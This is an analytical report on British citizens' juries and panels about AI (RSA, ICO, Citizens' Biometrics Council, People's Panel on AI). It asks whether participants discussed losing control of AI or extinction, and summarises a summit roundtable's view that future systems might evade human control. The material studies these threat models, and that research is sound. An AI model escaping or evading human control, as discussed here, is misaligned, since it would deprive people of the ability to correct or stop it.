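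*Researching Public Trust in Datafication* (Kennedy, Steedman and Jones, 2022) describes a one-day jury of 12 people in 2019 at which two of the three researchers were the witnesses. They set out to be neutral experts, who explain a debate as a teacher might, rather than advocates for one side. Even so, they argue that who they were and how they spoke shaped the jurors' conclusions, and that any other witnesses would have shaped them too. Jurors who hear from advocates can at least see that there is a disagreement, but they would find it much harder to notice if a neutral expert left one out.

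The forecast itself was too strong. The RSA cites no survey of what experts thought in 2018, and no average of expert opinion could justify the words "at least". If half of a group of researchers expect human-level AI after 2060, the other half expect it earlier, some of them perhaps much earlier. A person worried about danger needs to hear about the early dates as well as the middle one. An equally short alternative would have been "Most experts think it will take decades, but some think it could be sooner."

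If "decades" means two or more, the briefing ruled out human-level AI before 2038. In 2026, Brown found fears in the AI industry of extinction within the decade, which would require very capable systems well before 2038. Those fears don't prove when such systems will arrive, and Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to say when people might lose control of AI. But jurors might well have drawn different conclusions if they had been told that the timing was unknown, rather than that human-level AI was decades away.

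More importantly, the briefing answered only two of the six questions, even if it was entirely correct. Whether human-level AI is five years away or impossible matters little to the question of what to do when a system learns something nobody intended, because narrow systems can do that too. It also matters little to the question about stopping a system from learning, to which the RSA recorded a sensible reply, that training on new data would end before the system came into use. The juror who asked about unintended learning asked a good question, given the evidence in the Singapore Consensus about existing systems.

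The favourable reading is therefore right about ADS, and the unfavourable one about general AI. There is little sign that anyone settled the remaining questions. They seem to have become requests for testing, audits and human supervision, which are useful for an unreliable hiring program but may or may not be enough for a more capable system.

### Recruitment, healthcare and policing

Most of the jury's conclusions came from three cases, and the RSA found that the jurors' concerns became clearer and more practical once they examined particular systems.

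An employment lawyer presented the first case, on hiring. He explained that firms use algorithms to sift applications because a machine does not get tired or distracted, but that the algorithm may learn the firm's existing prejudices. One product, HireVue, also analyses applicants' voices and faces in video interviews and compares them with those of current employees. Jurors doubted the science behind this. They also asked whether a company of white men would end up with a program that favours white men. They were warmer towards ADS for promotions and pay rises, where a line manager would otherwise decide. One woman, who believed her employer was discriminating against her because of her age, said she would prefer the machine. The lawyer pointed out that a system that decides whom to promote could also indicate whom to dismiss.

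Jurors were most supportive of automated decisions in healthcare. Johan Ordish of the PHG Foundation, a health policy institute at the University of Cambridge, showed them InnerEye, which marks out anatomy on scans to help doctors find and treat tumours. Most were impressed, apparently because they trusted the NHS and knew that it was short of money. But they worried about excessive diagnosis, about insurers getting their data, and about software denying older patients expensive treatment. Ordish replied that doctors already make such choices and asked why a machine's help was worse, to test whether jurors objected to the machine or to the rationing. Asheem Singh, who headed the RSA's work on technology, noted that jurors had more sympathy for clinicians who use ADS than for the police.

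The policing case was the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, which Durham Constabulary used on people it had arrested. HART used 34 pieces of information, mostly about past offences, to predict whether a person's risk of reoffending was low, moderate or high. Those at moderate risk could join a four-month programme called Checkpoint and avoid prosecution if they completed it. Jurors questioned HART's 62% accuracy rate and its use of postcodes, which might disadvantage people from particular neighbourhoods. They also asked whether custody sergeants could overrule HART, and whether it would eventually replace them. The two experts repeatedly assured the jurors that a sergeant made the decision.

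Facial recognition worried the jurors more. South Wales Police's system had wrongly flagged more than 2,400 people in 15 deployments, and it was wrong 91% of the time. Many jurors also thought the police were institutionally racist and would use even an accurate system in a racist way. "It's not the system that's biased, it's the people operating the system," one said, referring to its use at the Notting Hill Carnival. The executive summary prints this remark under both policing and the NHS, which makes the jurors appear suspicious of the NHS, though they mostly trusted it. Participants in the two extra workshops agreed about the police. One said it is easy to accept 70% accuracy "if you're never at risk of being stopped and searched".

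In all three cases, the jurors thought the danger came from the people and institutions around the software, or from the software's mistakes. They wanted a person involved in every important decision, and insisted on this most in healthcare. They were asking for human oversight of decisions, which does not count as a mention of loss of control. One juror in the healthcare discussion asked, "What if the ADS is malfunctioning?", but the worry was that a patient would wrongly lose treatment.

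### Explanations, with the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute

The RSA ran a further session with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, on what people should be told after an automated decision. The ICO held its own juries on the subject in 2019.

Jurors wanted rejected job applicants to get specific feedback that would help them do better next time, and hoped that ADS would supply it faster than employers do now. Such feedback is close to what specialists call a counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what would have changed the decision. The medical case was an imaginary system that predicts whether a patient would benefit from a treatment, which the organisers chose because it was more controversial than InnerEye. Some jurors thought a counterfactual explanation would be inappropriate here,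 since patients can do little about the factors that count against them. They wanted to hear the news in person, from someone capable of empathy, and to learn which policy the decision followed, what the alternatives were and how to challenge it.

Jurors generally valued accuracy over explanation in healthcare, as long as the data were sound. In the HART case, they wanted a clear account of the criteria and a way to appeal to a human. The discussion rested throughout on the assumption that the system was doing its job and that the remaining problem was how to tell people about it. This left little room to ask whether a self-learning system would keep doing its job.

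### What became of the questions

The executive summary of the RSA's report lists seven conditions. Training data should be unbiased and anonymised, and organisations should collect no more of it than they need. Law and policy should set out who is responsible for testing, monitoring and audit, and the audits should be independent. There should be accountability, for example through a legal right to an explanation and an appeal. Safeguards should be empathetic and proportionate to the harm a system could do.

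None of the conditions mentions loss of control, and none addresses general or malicious AI. The monitoring condition was included because jurors feared that organisations would go on using inaccurate or discriminatory systems. Testing and monitoring might still catch a system that had learned something unintended, so the conditions could help against loss of control.

The fuller list in chapter 4 is somewhat closer to the jurors' original questions. It includes a robust back-up in case a system malfunctions, and staff with the training and confidence to disagree with the system. According to the list, jurors also thought it crucial that ADS only make predictions and leave decisions to people. This last condition is not among the seven either, although human oversight appears elsewhere in the summary and the RSA restored the condition for criminal justice in its press release. In the same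 press release, Singh warned of a future in which "regulators lose control of these systems", meaning that companies and public bodies were adopting AI too fast for regulators to keep up.

Chapter 4 ends with 16 questions that the jurors recommended other citizens ask about ADS, such as who profits and how to challenge a decision. The executive summary includes all of them except "Will expertise of AI become more varied in the future?" The jurors recommended this question even though Montgomery had answered nearly the same one from a juror after her talk.

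## The ICO juries and the Citizens' Biometrics Council: narrow questions

The RSA's jurors asked about control after a general introduction to AI. The next two exercises had narrower subjects. In 2019 the ICO asked two juries to weigh the accuracy of AI systems against how well the systems' decisions can be explained. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute asked its Citizens' Biometrics Council about technologies that recognise faces, voices and fingerprints.

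Nothing in the published reports of either exercise counts as a mention of loss of control or extinction. When participants talked about control, they nearly always meant control over data, the police or companies.

### A choice between accuracy and explanation

In April 2018 the British government asked the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute to write guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. The ICO wanted to know what those people expected, so it and a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester commissioned two juries. The centre was studying what the public thought of AI in healthcare, which is probably why two of the juries' four cases were medical.

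The first jury met in Coventry from 18 to 22 February 2019 and the second in Manchester from 25 February to 1 March, according to the Jefferson Center, whose staff facilitated both. Each had 18 members. The organisers chose them from 451 applicants to match the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and paid them £500 for the five days.

To get a typical mix of opinions, the organisers also asked applicants how comfortable they were with the idea that more decisions could go ahead without any human intervention as automated systems improve. Of the 36 people chosen, 23 were not very comfortable or not at all comfortable, about the same proportion as in the RSA's national survey. This question was closer to the subject of handing power to machines than the one the jurors then spent a week on, but the organisers used it only to select jurors.

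Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, give the jury question as "Should AI systems give an explanation, even if that results in less accurate decisions?" The most accurate systems often use deep learning, in which a large network finds patterns in data on its own, and even its makers can't say exactly how it reached a particular decision. Simpler systems are easier to explain but may make more mistakes.

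Four witnesses spoke on the first two days, according to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report*. One described the trade-off between accuracy and explanations, and another described the law. Andre Freitas then argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield argued for putting explanations first. On the third and fourth days, jurors considered four situations in which an organisation had to choose between three imaginary systems.

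| System | How it works | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An expert system, which follows set rules | 75%, worse than a human expert | Full: anyone can trace the reasoning from start to end |
| B | A random forest, which combines many simple decision trees | 85%, about as good as a human expert | Partial: it shows which factors matter, but not how |
| C | Deep learning | 95%, better than a human expert | None |

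The organisers picked these percentages to make the choice clear and consistent in every situation. They did not claim that real systems perform like this.

### How the 36 jurors voted

Jurors listed the advantages and disadvantages of each system in small groups, then voted anonymously and gave up to three reasons. The last row of the table shows how many jurors thought it very or fairly important for the person affected to get an explanation.

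| | Diagnosing strokes | Matching kidneys to patients | Shortlisting job applicants | Choosing offenders for rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| System B | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| System C | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Explanation important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

In the two medical cases, nearly everybody chose the system that gave no explanations. Jurors thought a fast and correct diagnosis would save lives after a stroke, and better matching would waste fewer kidneys. A group in Coventry compared being offered a kidney to winning the lottery, in that you need to know you have won but not the order in which the balls came out. Jurors also saw little use in an explanation that patients could not act on. The RSA's jurors also generally put accuracy first in healthcare.

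Jurors thought explanations would be more useful to a rejected job applicant, who could learn from one and do better next time. They cared less about accuracy here because they doubted that there was a single best person for a job. The two juries disagreed most about this case. Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the compromise, system B.

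The fourth case, choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution, resembled Durham's HART. Van der Veer and colleagues observed that jurors debated it more passionately than the other cases. Many wanted offenders to know which parts of their behaviour to change, and thought an explanation could start a conversation between an offender and the police. One juror in Manchester doubted that AI could detect anything as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend. The eight jurors who chose system C did so partly because they thought it would lower the risk to the public and remove the prejudices of individual officers.

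On the last day, jurors answered general questions about AI decisions. Most thought the importance of an explanation depended on the context, and none wanted an explanation in every context. Only one juror thought AI should explain its decisions where a human would not normally do so.

### What the jurors did not hear about system C

The ICO acknowledges weaknesses in this design. Some experts, including participants in its March 2019 discussions with industry, regard the choice between accuracy and explanation as a false one, because there are ways to explain even highly accurate systems. The ICO also accepts that the juries arguably overemphasised accuracy and that the organisers left out information about robustness, meaning how well a system performs when conditions change. It says these choices may have led jurors to trust the systems' accuracy too much and give too little thought to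 the value of explanations.

The organisers made these assumptions to keep matters simple, to distinguish the systems clearly and to learn what people think of very accurate but opaque systems, which may become common. That is a fair aim, but the votes for system C show what people would choose if 95% accuracy were guaranteed, and a hospital that buys a real system gets no such guarantee.

The ICO's second concern is that the wording of the questions may have encouraged jurors to imagine themselves as patients who get the right answer. System C would give 950 out of 1,000 patients the right answer and 50 the wrong one. Some people from industry wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis. But system A would have made five times as many mistakes, so a juror who thought about the 50 misdiagnosed patients could still reasonably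 have chosen system C.

The witnesses may also partly explain the difference between the medical cases and the others. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that in the medical cases jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people who have had strokes. In the other two cases they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from anyone who had lost a job or been arrested because of a computer's decision.

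Of these gaps, the missing information about robustness matters most for control. One of the RSA's jurors had asked what would happen if a system learned in a way nobody intended. The ICO's jurors had less reason to wonder about this, because the organisers had told them in advance how often each system would be right. A system whose accuracy is fixed at 95% may make mistakes, but its behaviour will not change unexpectedly.

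### The nearest remarks to loss of control

Participants in the ICO's juries made three kinds of remarks that come close to the subject. The first was about human involvement. In the criminal justice case, jurors doubted that AI could do something so complicated without human interference, and they worried about the long-term effects of wrong decisions. They wanted human oversight of decisions, which does not count as discussing the subject.

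The second is about doctors. Jurors feared that doctors would rely too much on a fully automated system for diagnosing strokes and lose valuable skills. One juror in Coventry predicted that doctors would stop trusting themselves when a machine was almost always right, and would sometimes follow it when it was wrong, especially if it gave no explanation. This is a good account of how people could give up control without a machine taking it. But the worry is about hospital software that the NHS could withdraw, so it does not count, though the Singapore Consensus's broader definition might include it.

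The third kind comes from Manchester, where jurors disliked how little anyone could know about deep learning. One group praised system B because it worked "without developing unknowable deep learning iterations". One objection to system C in the stroke case was that nobody could interrogate it and so nobody could improve its results. Being unable to correct an AI system is part of the definition of loss of control. But these jurors were comparing products that an employer or hospital might buy, and none of them suggested that the buyer would be unable to switch system C off.

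Neither van der Veer and colleagues nor the ICO reports any talk of takeover, science fiction or machines acting on their own. The jurors did say that people needed educating about AI. About 40% of their suggestions for building confidence in AI decisions concerned education or awareness, and one proposed topic was "common misconceptions". The ICO does not say what these misconceptions were. They may have included ideas about robots from films, since people at one of the industry discussions complained about the media's distorted portrayal of AI, but they may also have been more mundane.

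The absence of such talk is weak evidence about what the jurors thought. The six counted mentions from the RSA's jury were all questions. The researchers in Coventry and Manchester also recorded jurors' questions and sorted them by scenario and topic, but neither the paper nor the ICO's report prints them. Both mostly print jurors' reasons for preferring system A, B or C. A juror who feared superintelligent machines would have had little reason to mention them when explaining a vote on the kidney transplant scenario.

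The juries influenced policy on the question they were asked. HeRC, a health research centre at the University of Manchester, records that jurors and policymakers met in May 2019 to take the findings forward. Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that a universal right to an explanation might not serve people well, and that the rules should differ between fields. In their later guidance, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute tell organisations to be open and accountable about AI decisions, and to consider their context and their effects on individuals and society.

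### Sixty hours on faces, voices and fingerprints

In 2019, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a moratorium on facial recognition until there were proper legal and ethical conditions for using it. A survey later that year showed that most of the British public wanted tighter limits on the technology. The institute then set up the Citizens' Biometrics Council to find out what people would say once they knew more.

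The Council met in two groups, one from the Bristol area and one from the Manchester area. Peppin reports that the organisers had hoped for 60 members but that some withdrew because of COVID-19, which left 50 even after further recruitment. Workshops began in person in February 2020, stopped in March when the country went into lockdown, and ran online from September to October.

Each group had three blocks of workshops. The first explained how biometric technologies work and introduced their possible harms. The second covered privacy, consent, bias, public safety and data protection. In the third, members studied the law and wrote their recommendations. The institute lists 14 expert speakers, including a campaigner from Big Brother Watch, a strategist from London's Metropolitan Police, staff of companies that sell the technology, and the former commissioners for biometrics and surveillance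 cameras. Three of the speakers, from the police, the ICO and a technology company, also belonged to the group that advised on whether the process was balanced. Given where they worked, this overlap is unlikely to have tilted the Council towards the institute's own position.

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023), the council's members devised the question of what is or isn't ok themselves, and the first weekend's schedule included time for this. They therefore had more say over their question than participants in the RSA's or the ICO's juries had over theirs. But the institute had chosen biometrics as the subject before it recruited anyone, and a question about biometrics was unlikely to lead to a discussion of AI in general, however it was worded.

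### The recommendations and the risks behind them

The members wrote 31 recommendations, which differ on some points, such as how far the police should use the technology. The table lists the main risks they discussed and some of their proposals.

| Risk | What worried members | Some of their proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Weak regulation | The law had fallen behind the technology, and too many bodies shared responsibility for it | A Biometrics Act with prison among its penalties; one independent body that can grant or refuse licences |
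| Surveillance | The police could put anyone on a watchlist | No use of biometrics for social control; a proper definition of national security |
| Bias and error | Facial recognition works less well on Black and Asian faces and could make racist policing worse | Accuracy of 99% for police uses and at least 95% for others; more diverse data and developers |
| Lack of consent | People who refuse may lose a service or have to wait longer for it | Clear opt-in consent that nobody can assume; fair ways to opt out |
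| Insecure data | Nobody can change a fingerprint or an eye after a thief has copied the data | Better security before biometrics spread further; deletion when a customer leaves |

Many of these worries came from experience. A young Black man asked whether the people using the technology would share the prejudice that already got people like him stopped for no reason. Another member, who has a soft voice and a slight lisp, said strangers often guess his sexuality from how he speaks, and he did not want machines to do the same. A member with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, could not get a phone to recognise their fingerprint reliably. Members also saw benefits, particularly for public safety, and some were willing to give up a little privacy in return.

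A comparison with the ICO's juries shows how much the form of a question can affect the answer. In the criminal justice case, 28 of the ICO's 36 jurors chose a system with an accuracy of 75% or 85%, because they had to accept lower accuracy to get an explanation. The Council's members faced no such trade-off, and people who can ask for everything they want usually do. They asked for both near-perfect accuracy from the police and clear information, and one recommendation called for 100% accuracy. The technologies differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

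Some speakers asked members to imagine the opposite problem, a technology that never made mistakes and so gave those who use it for surveillance an even more powerful tool. Peppin found that members largely saw little difference, because they thought all biometric technologies carried risks and needed safeguards. This is the only point in the Council's record where speakers asked members to consider a much more capable technology, and the danger they described was still how people might use it.

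Like the ICO's jurors, members also wanted human oversight of decisions. One thought a person and a machine together would be safer than either alone, and another wanted trained staff who could explain errors and show some empathy.

### The return of 30 members in November 2022

Two years later the ICO was drafting guidance on biometric data and wanted to know whether it addressed the Council's recommendations. Within 48 hours of being invited, 32 of the original members had agreed to return, and the organisers chose 30. They met online on 1, 10 and 17 November 2022 for a little over five hours in total. ICO staff presented the draft guidance and their work on future technologies, then members discussed both in small groups.

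Most members were pleased that the ICO had listened to them, and found its plans on fairness, consent and transparency reassuring. They were less sure that anyone would obey the ICO. "Whether they really have the teeth is questionable," one said. Members suspected that a very large company would treat a fine of a few million pounds as a cost of doing business, and asked how the ICO would even know which companies were using the technology. They voted 25 to four that specific rules mattered more than general guidance. Many still wanted a new law, which the ICO has no power to make.

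Some members also feared that disabled people and those without smartphones would lose access to services, and several objected to a video about monitoring pupils' attention in class.

Members also voted, 17 to 12, that governance should be "future-proofed" for later developments rather than deal with uses that exist now. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that they were uneasy about how quickly biometrics were developing and about undesirable uses that nobody could yet foresee. Their examples concerned more intrusive technology and laws that fail to keep up, so the vote was not about loss of control. But it suggests that members who had said little about the distant future in 2020 were willing to think about it when asked.

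### What members meant by "control"

The word "control" appears often in the two Council reports. The table sorts some of the clearest uses by what the speaker was talking about. The first three are from 2020 and the others from 2022.

| Members' words | What they were talking about |
|---|---|
| It is not ok to use biometrics for "social control" | Governments' power over citizens |
| "They all need to be controlled" | Rules for organisations that sell or share data |
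| "how we control it and who has access to the data" | Rules for biometrics and the data they collect |
| "it's a hell of a task to try and control this" | The ICO's ability to police so many uses |
| "I think that's just control" | Schools' power over pupils |

In the first and last rows, members feared that institutions would have too much control over people. In the others, they feared that the public and its regulators would have too little control over institutions and the tools they use. Only the third row might refer to control over the technology itself, but the speaker immediately went on to ask who could see the data. These members mostly feared that a biometric system would do what its owner wanted, and none suggested that it might do something its owner could not stop.

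The word "extinction" appears only in the name of Extinction Rebellion, the environmental group. A member who had attended its London protests wondered whether the police might be watching them as a result. Science fiction is almost as rare. In the 2022 discussion about schools, someone worried that biometrics would go so far "that we're going to have robots instead of children". Given the video about monitoring pupils, the speaker most likely meant that constant supervision would make children behave like robots, not that machines would replace them.

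The remark with which Peppin closes the main part of the 2021 report is harder to classify. A member told the story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water because it doesn't notice the change. The member feared that the public might be the frog, and that in 20 years "people don't realise what's happened until it's too late". People who fear a gradual loss of control over AI describe it in much the same way. But the member doesn't say what will have happened, and after 60 hours on biometrics, most likely meant permanent surveillance. This report therefore doesn't count the remark as a concern about losing control over AI, though it is the closest the Council came to expressing a fear of a permanent change that nobody chose.

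We can infer slightly more from the Council's silence about loss of control than from that of the ICO's juries. Peppin had transcripts of the workshops, and members could recommend whatever they liked. If many of them had linked facial recognition with machines escaping control, the link would probably have appeared somewhere. Its absence is not surprising, since a camera that matches faces shows no sign of having its own goals. But this is evidence only about how members saw biometrics. Nobody asked them whether people might one day lose control of AI, and a member who worried about it a great deal could have spent all 60 hours discussing fingerprints and police cameras without having reason to mention it.

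## The People's Panel on AI of 2023: public deliberation beside the AI Safety Summit

The People's Panel on AI met in London from 31 October to 3 November 2023, while the British government was holding its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The panel had much more reason to discuss losing control of AI than the Citizens' Biometrics Council did, because loss of control was one of the summit's two main subjects. Panel members watched a recording of the summit's working groups reporting back, and one of those groups had spent its session on loss of control. The next day the panel presented seven recommendations, none of which mentions losing control of AI or human extinction.

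### Twelve people and six weeks

Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have a say in how organisations use data and AI. According to its *People's Panel on AI*, the idea for the panel came from a podcast episode about citizens' juries and the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel of voters studies a ballot measure and reports to the electorate. Someone at the organisation then wrote a rough concept note for a similar review of the AI Safety Summit and the events around it. The argument was that everyone would feel the effects of AI, so industry, government and elite institutions shouldn't shape the debate alone. The panel's task was to give a public verdict on AI, with recommendations for government, industry, civil society and academia.

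The panel took six weeks to design and deliver. Hopkins Van Mil, a social research company, facilitated it, and the organisers had an advisory group. The Mozilla Foundation was the main funder, with other support from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public, and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery. None of these is an AI company, unlike DeepMind, which had paid for the RSA's jury.

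Connected by Data published bulletins throughout the week, most of them by Tim Davies, its research and practice director. Davies reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023) that more than 490 people from an opt-in list expressed an interest. The Sortition Foundation drew 12 of them at random within quotas. They were aged 22 to 70 and came from across England. In later accounts, the panel has 11 members.

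The quotas covered people's experience of AI, from those who could confidently explain it to those who had never thought about it, but not their attitudes to it. The RSA and the ICO had both tried to recruit a typical mix of optimists and worriers, whereas the mix on the People's Panel depended on chance and on who volunteered. With 11 or 12 members, two unusually anxious people would have made a large difference.

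### A summit about frontier AI and a fringe about everything else

Before the summit, the UK Government said it would focus on two kinds of risk from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. One was misuse, for example by someone seeking help with a biological attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want aligned with their values and intentions. The government's published programme included a separate roundtable on each risk.

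The AI Fringe, a separate series of public events, ran from 30 October to 3 November. Its organisers wanted to widen the discussion beyond frontier safety and include people such discussions usually leave out. According to Connected by Data (2024), the original aim was to bring industry, academia and civil society together to talk about AI's current effects on society, "rather than purely existential harms".

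Panel members attended the Fringe in person and saw the summit only on video. So although the panel was the exercise held closest to a summit on loss of control, it spent most of its time at an event designed to discuss other topics.

In February 2024 the AI Fringe published a collection of perspectives from the groups that had taken part. The industry chapter describes existential risks as important but "outside the general public's sphere of influence", whereas AI's everyday effects shape people's opinions. Lack of personal influence is a poor reason for keeping the subject away from the public. Few people can personally influence the safety of a nuclear power station either, but they can vote for a government that inspects it. The chapter also calls for the government to make provisions for existential risks, and the public would presumably have to pay for those provisions.

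### What the panel heard

The table shows the programme. The first session was online and the others were in London.

| Day | What members did | Whom they heard or met |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 25 October | A two-hour introduction | The organisers |
| Tuesday 31 October | Discussed the AI already around them; attended the Fringe at the British Library | Nick Clegg of Meta; Madhumita Murgia of the *Financial Times*; Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist, and Chloe Smith MP; Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation |
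| Wednesday 1 November | Tried generative AI tools; visited the Hopes and Fears Lab; attended a session on public voice | Scientists who use AI in health, education and work; researchers on truth and fairness |
| Thursday 2 November | Attended sessions on work and democracy; watched the summit's closing plenary; questioned four experts; imagined the world in 2028 | Katie Arthur of the government's technology department; Martin Tisné of Luminate; Jack Stilgoe of Responsible AI UK; Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work; Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, among others |
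| Friday 3 November | Agreed and presented recommendations | An audience that included techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google |

Tuesday's session at the British Library included a discussion of the need for the current conversation on AI safety. Somebody very probably mentioned loss of control or extinction, even if only to argue that they get too much attention. But *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (Davies, 2023) names the speakers without reporting their views on either risk.

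The clearest case came on Thursday, when members watched recordings of the plenary that had closed the summit's first day, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023). Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* confirms that the roundtable chairs reported back in a livestream. Unless the panel skipped part of the recordings, members heard the report from the roundtable on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo.

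The conclusions are in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Teo's group judged that existing systems were relatively easy to control, because they needed human prompting, usually failed at planning towards a goal over time and could do little in the real world. It thought future models would probably be more capable in all three respects. The group thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evaded human control, but it found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI. It suggested that governments might restrict or even pause some development of frontier AI, which would work only if they could stop bad actors from getting around the rules.

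The People's Panel was better briefed on future AI than the RSA's jurors, who had heard that human-level AI was at least decades away. The panel heard that specialists did not know what future systems would do. Evidence cited in the Singapore Consensus has since undercut the reassuring part of the panel's briefing, but the uncertainty mattered more for a panel making recommendations about the future.

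It was also very short. Teo was one of eight chairs, and the recording was only one item in a day that included two Fringe sessions and a meeting with experts. Some of the other roundtables also touched on the subject. The group on science, chaired by Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wanted AI to have off switches that nobody could remove. Schaake's group used "existential" differently, for the threat that AI already poses to democracy, human rights and equality. Panel members saw Teo only on a screen but heard Schaake in person the same day, at the session on democracy, so some of them may have come away thinking that an existential threat was mainly a threat to elections.

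The four experts who met the panel on Thursday discussed what different institutions should do to govern AI. Judging by their affiliations, none of them specialised in loss of control, except possibly the civil servant. Panel members could have asked them whether Teo's group was right to consider a pause, but Connected by Data does not record that anyone did.

### Fears that came before the briefing

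At the first online session, the organisers asked members which AI issues they were already thinking about. Davies lists healthcare, social media, manipulated information, reliance on AI, AI safety and employment. What the organisers said earlier in the session may have influenced the answers, but members had not yet been to the Fringe or met its speakers, so this list is the best evidence of which concerns they brought with them.

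The questions under AI safety were how safe AI is and whether it can get into the wrong hands. The second is about misuse, and the first could be about anything from a wrong diagnosis to a machine nobody can stop. The item on reliance is closer to loss of control. Members wondered whether AI was just a tool and what would happen once people relied on it every day. People who study how society might gradually cede control to AI ask much the same thing. But no one is reported to have said that people would be unable to withdraw the tool, so this does not count as a mention of loss of control under the narrower rule. It probably would under the Singapore Consensus's broader definition.

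Each member also gave one word for how they felt about AI that evening. The word cloud contains "frightened", "nervous" and "trepidation", but also "curious", "intrigued" and "potential". Jeni Tennison, who founded Connected by Data, and her colleague Davies later wrote in *Let's give people power over AI* that fear was the predominant emotion at the start. The word cloud only partly supports this, though they may also have had later conversations in mind. The word cloud also doesn't show what members were frightened of.

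The only possible answer comes from Connected by Data's introduction to an online event it held in March 2024. The organisation argued that the public can understand AI even if, in some cases, they begin with no knowledge of it "or just uninformed 'fears' about 'robots taking over'". Its evidence was the panel itself, which suggests that one or more members had arrived with such fears. But the organisers may have used the inner quotation marks only to show that they found the idea naive.

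This is the only mention of takeover in Connected by Data's published accounts of the panel, and its source is unclear. If a member did say it at the outset, the fear came from a participant. The phrase appeared four months after the panel met, as an example of what people believe before they know anything, although the group chaired by Teo had considered something similar and decided that it could not rule it out.

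### How learning about limits made members more hopeful

On Wednesday morning, members tried ChatGPT and found that it had no information from after January 2022. It named Boris Johnson as prime minister, although two others had since taken office. "That really surprised me," one member said. In the afternoon they went to the Hopes and Fears Lab, which the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public describes as its flagship project, bringing scientists and the public together to talk about AI. Members left thinking that medical AI could do no better than existing doctors where it had no data to learn from, and that it mostly saved time.

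A facilitator said, "Understanding the limits seems to help us be more hopeful." Davies (2023) writes in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* that first encountering the tools could increase people's fears, but that finding out more put those fears in context. A facilitator quoted in the Fringe's collection said that a number of participants had fewer fears and a more positive attitude by the end of the week.

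Trying out AI products reassured some panel members, as it had some of the RSA's jurors, but an out-of-date chatbot shows little about what AI will be able to do later. Tennison and Davies mention that ChatGPT could not answer questions about that day's weather, but chatbots that search the web can now answer them easily. Members learned on Wednesday that AI had limits and heard on Thursday that future models would probably have fewer. No published account of the panel records whether anyone connected the two points.

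The organisers Tennison and Davies argue that narratives about "frontier" technology are intended to make it harder for people to question how they want technology to fit into their lives. If only AI's creators understand it, they get to set the terms. This explains why the panel began with smart speakers, social media and job application sites, which members already had some expertise in. It was a sensible way to give beginners confidence, but it also made present-day AI the starting point for the whole week. Someone can also consistently believe both that technology companies exploit the mystery around AI and that they may build something nobody can control.

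### Questions and red lines

In the session on public voice, panel members asked the speakers whether everyone was approaching AI the wrong way around and should instead start with what is good for society. That evening the panel worked on such questions, including how people want to work and travel, whether they need schools, and how AI could help with climate change. Some members felt that people were being offered "progress for progress sake".

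None of these questions is about control, but asking first what society needs could lead to a firmer position on catastrophic risk than anything in Teo's summary. A society that decides it does not need machines more capable than people has no reason to accept even a small chance of disaster to build them. The panel seems to have applied this reasoning to film scripts and jobs instead.

On the first day in London, members had asked a related question, whether AI has common sense and whether anyone could teach it to behave in a common-sense way. At the Royal Society's dialogue, the participant from Birmingham had asked what would happen if a machine went on teaching itself ethics. The panel's example was more modest, a job interviewer who notices body language, so its question belongs with present harms.

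On Thursday members wrote postcards from 2028, describing a world in which AI was going well. They imagined better cancer research, lessons tailored to each pupil, affordable housing and less time in front of screens. The first item on Connected by Data's list is that the future is not frightening, because people have had a good education about AI. The bulletin mentions no postcards from a 2028 in which AI had gone badly, which would have been an easy way to find out what members feared most.

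Hopkins Van Mil afterwards typed up the flip charts, transcribed the sessions and wrote a summary of findings. Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, sets out its main themes. Members valued kindness, empathy, a protected right to work and international involvement, and wanted AI to address problems people face today, including the struggles of younger generations. They also discussed red lines that AI should not cross:

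- It should not increase inequality or division in society.
- Nobody should use it for profiling that undermines equality.
- Nobody should use it to abuse personal data.
- It should not replace human contact where that is best for society, or take over critical roles such as those of judges and jurors.

The last of these resembles a conclusion of Teo's roundtable, that people should not hand some decisions over to an AI system. The roundtable was concerned about a society that relies on AI too much to take back control. The panel's reason, as far as Davies gives one, was that some jobs need a human being. The panel wanted human oversight of decisions, though a country that followed its advice would also be somewhat safer from the danger the roundtable described. None of the red lines Davies lists would forbid building a system that people could not switch off.

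### The review of the summit, and a weapon of mass destruction

On Friday morning the panel reviewed the week. Davies reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* that members were glad to have heard about jobs, education, elections and the creative industries, the need for regulation, and the politics of AI, including that not everyone thinks AI is a good idea. They also welcomed the acknowledgement of AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint statement, and the comparisons with safety in nuclear power and aviation.

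They had wanted to hear more about climate change, the power of technologists, the role of citizens and the current harms of AI, particularly through social media. They had also wanted to hear more about "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction".

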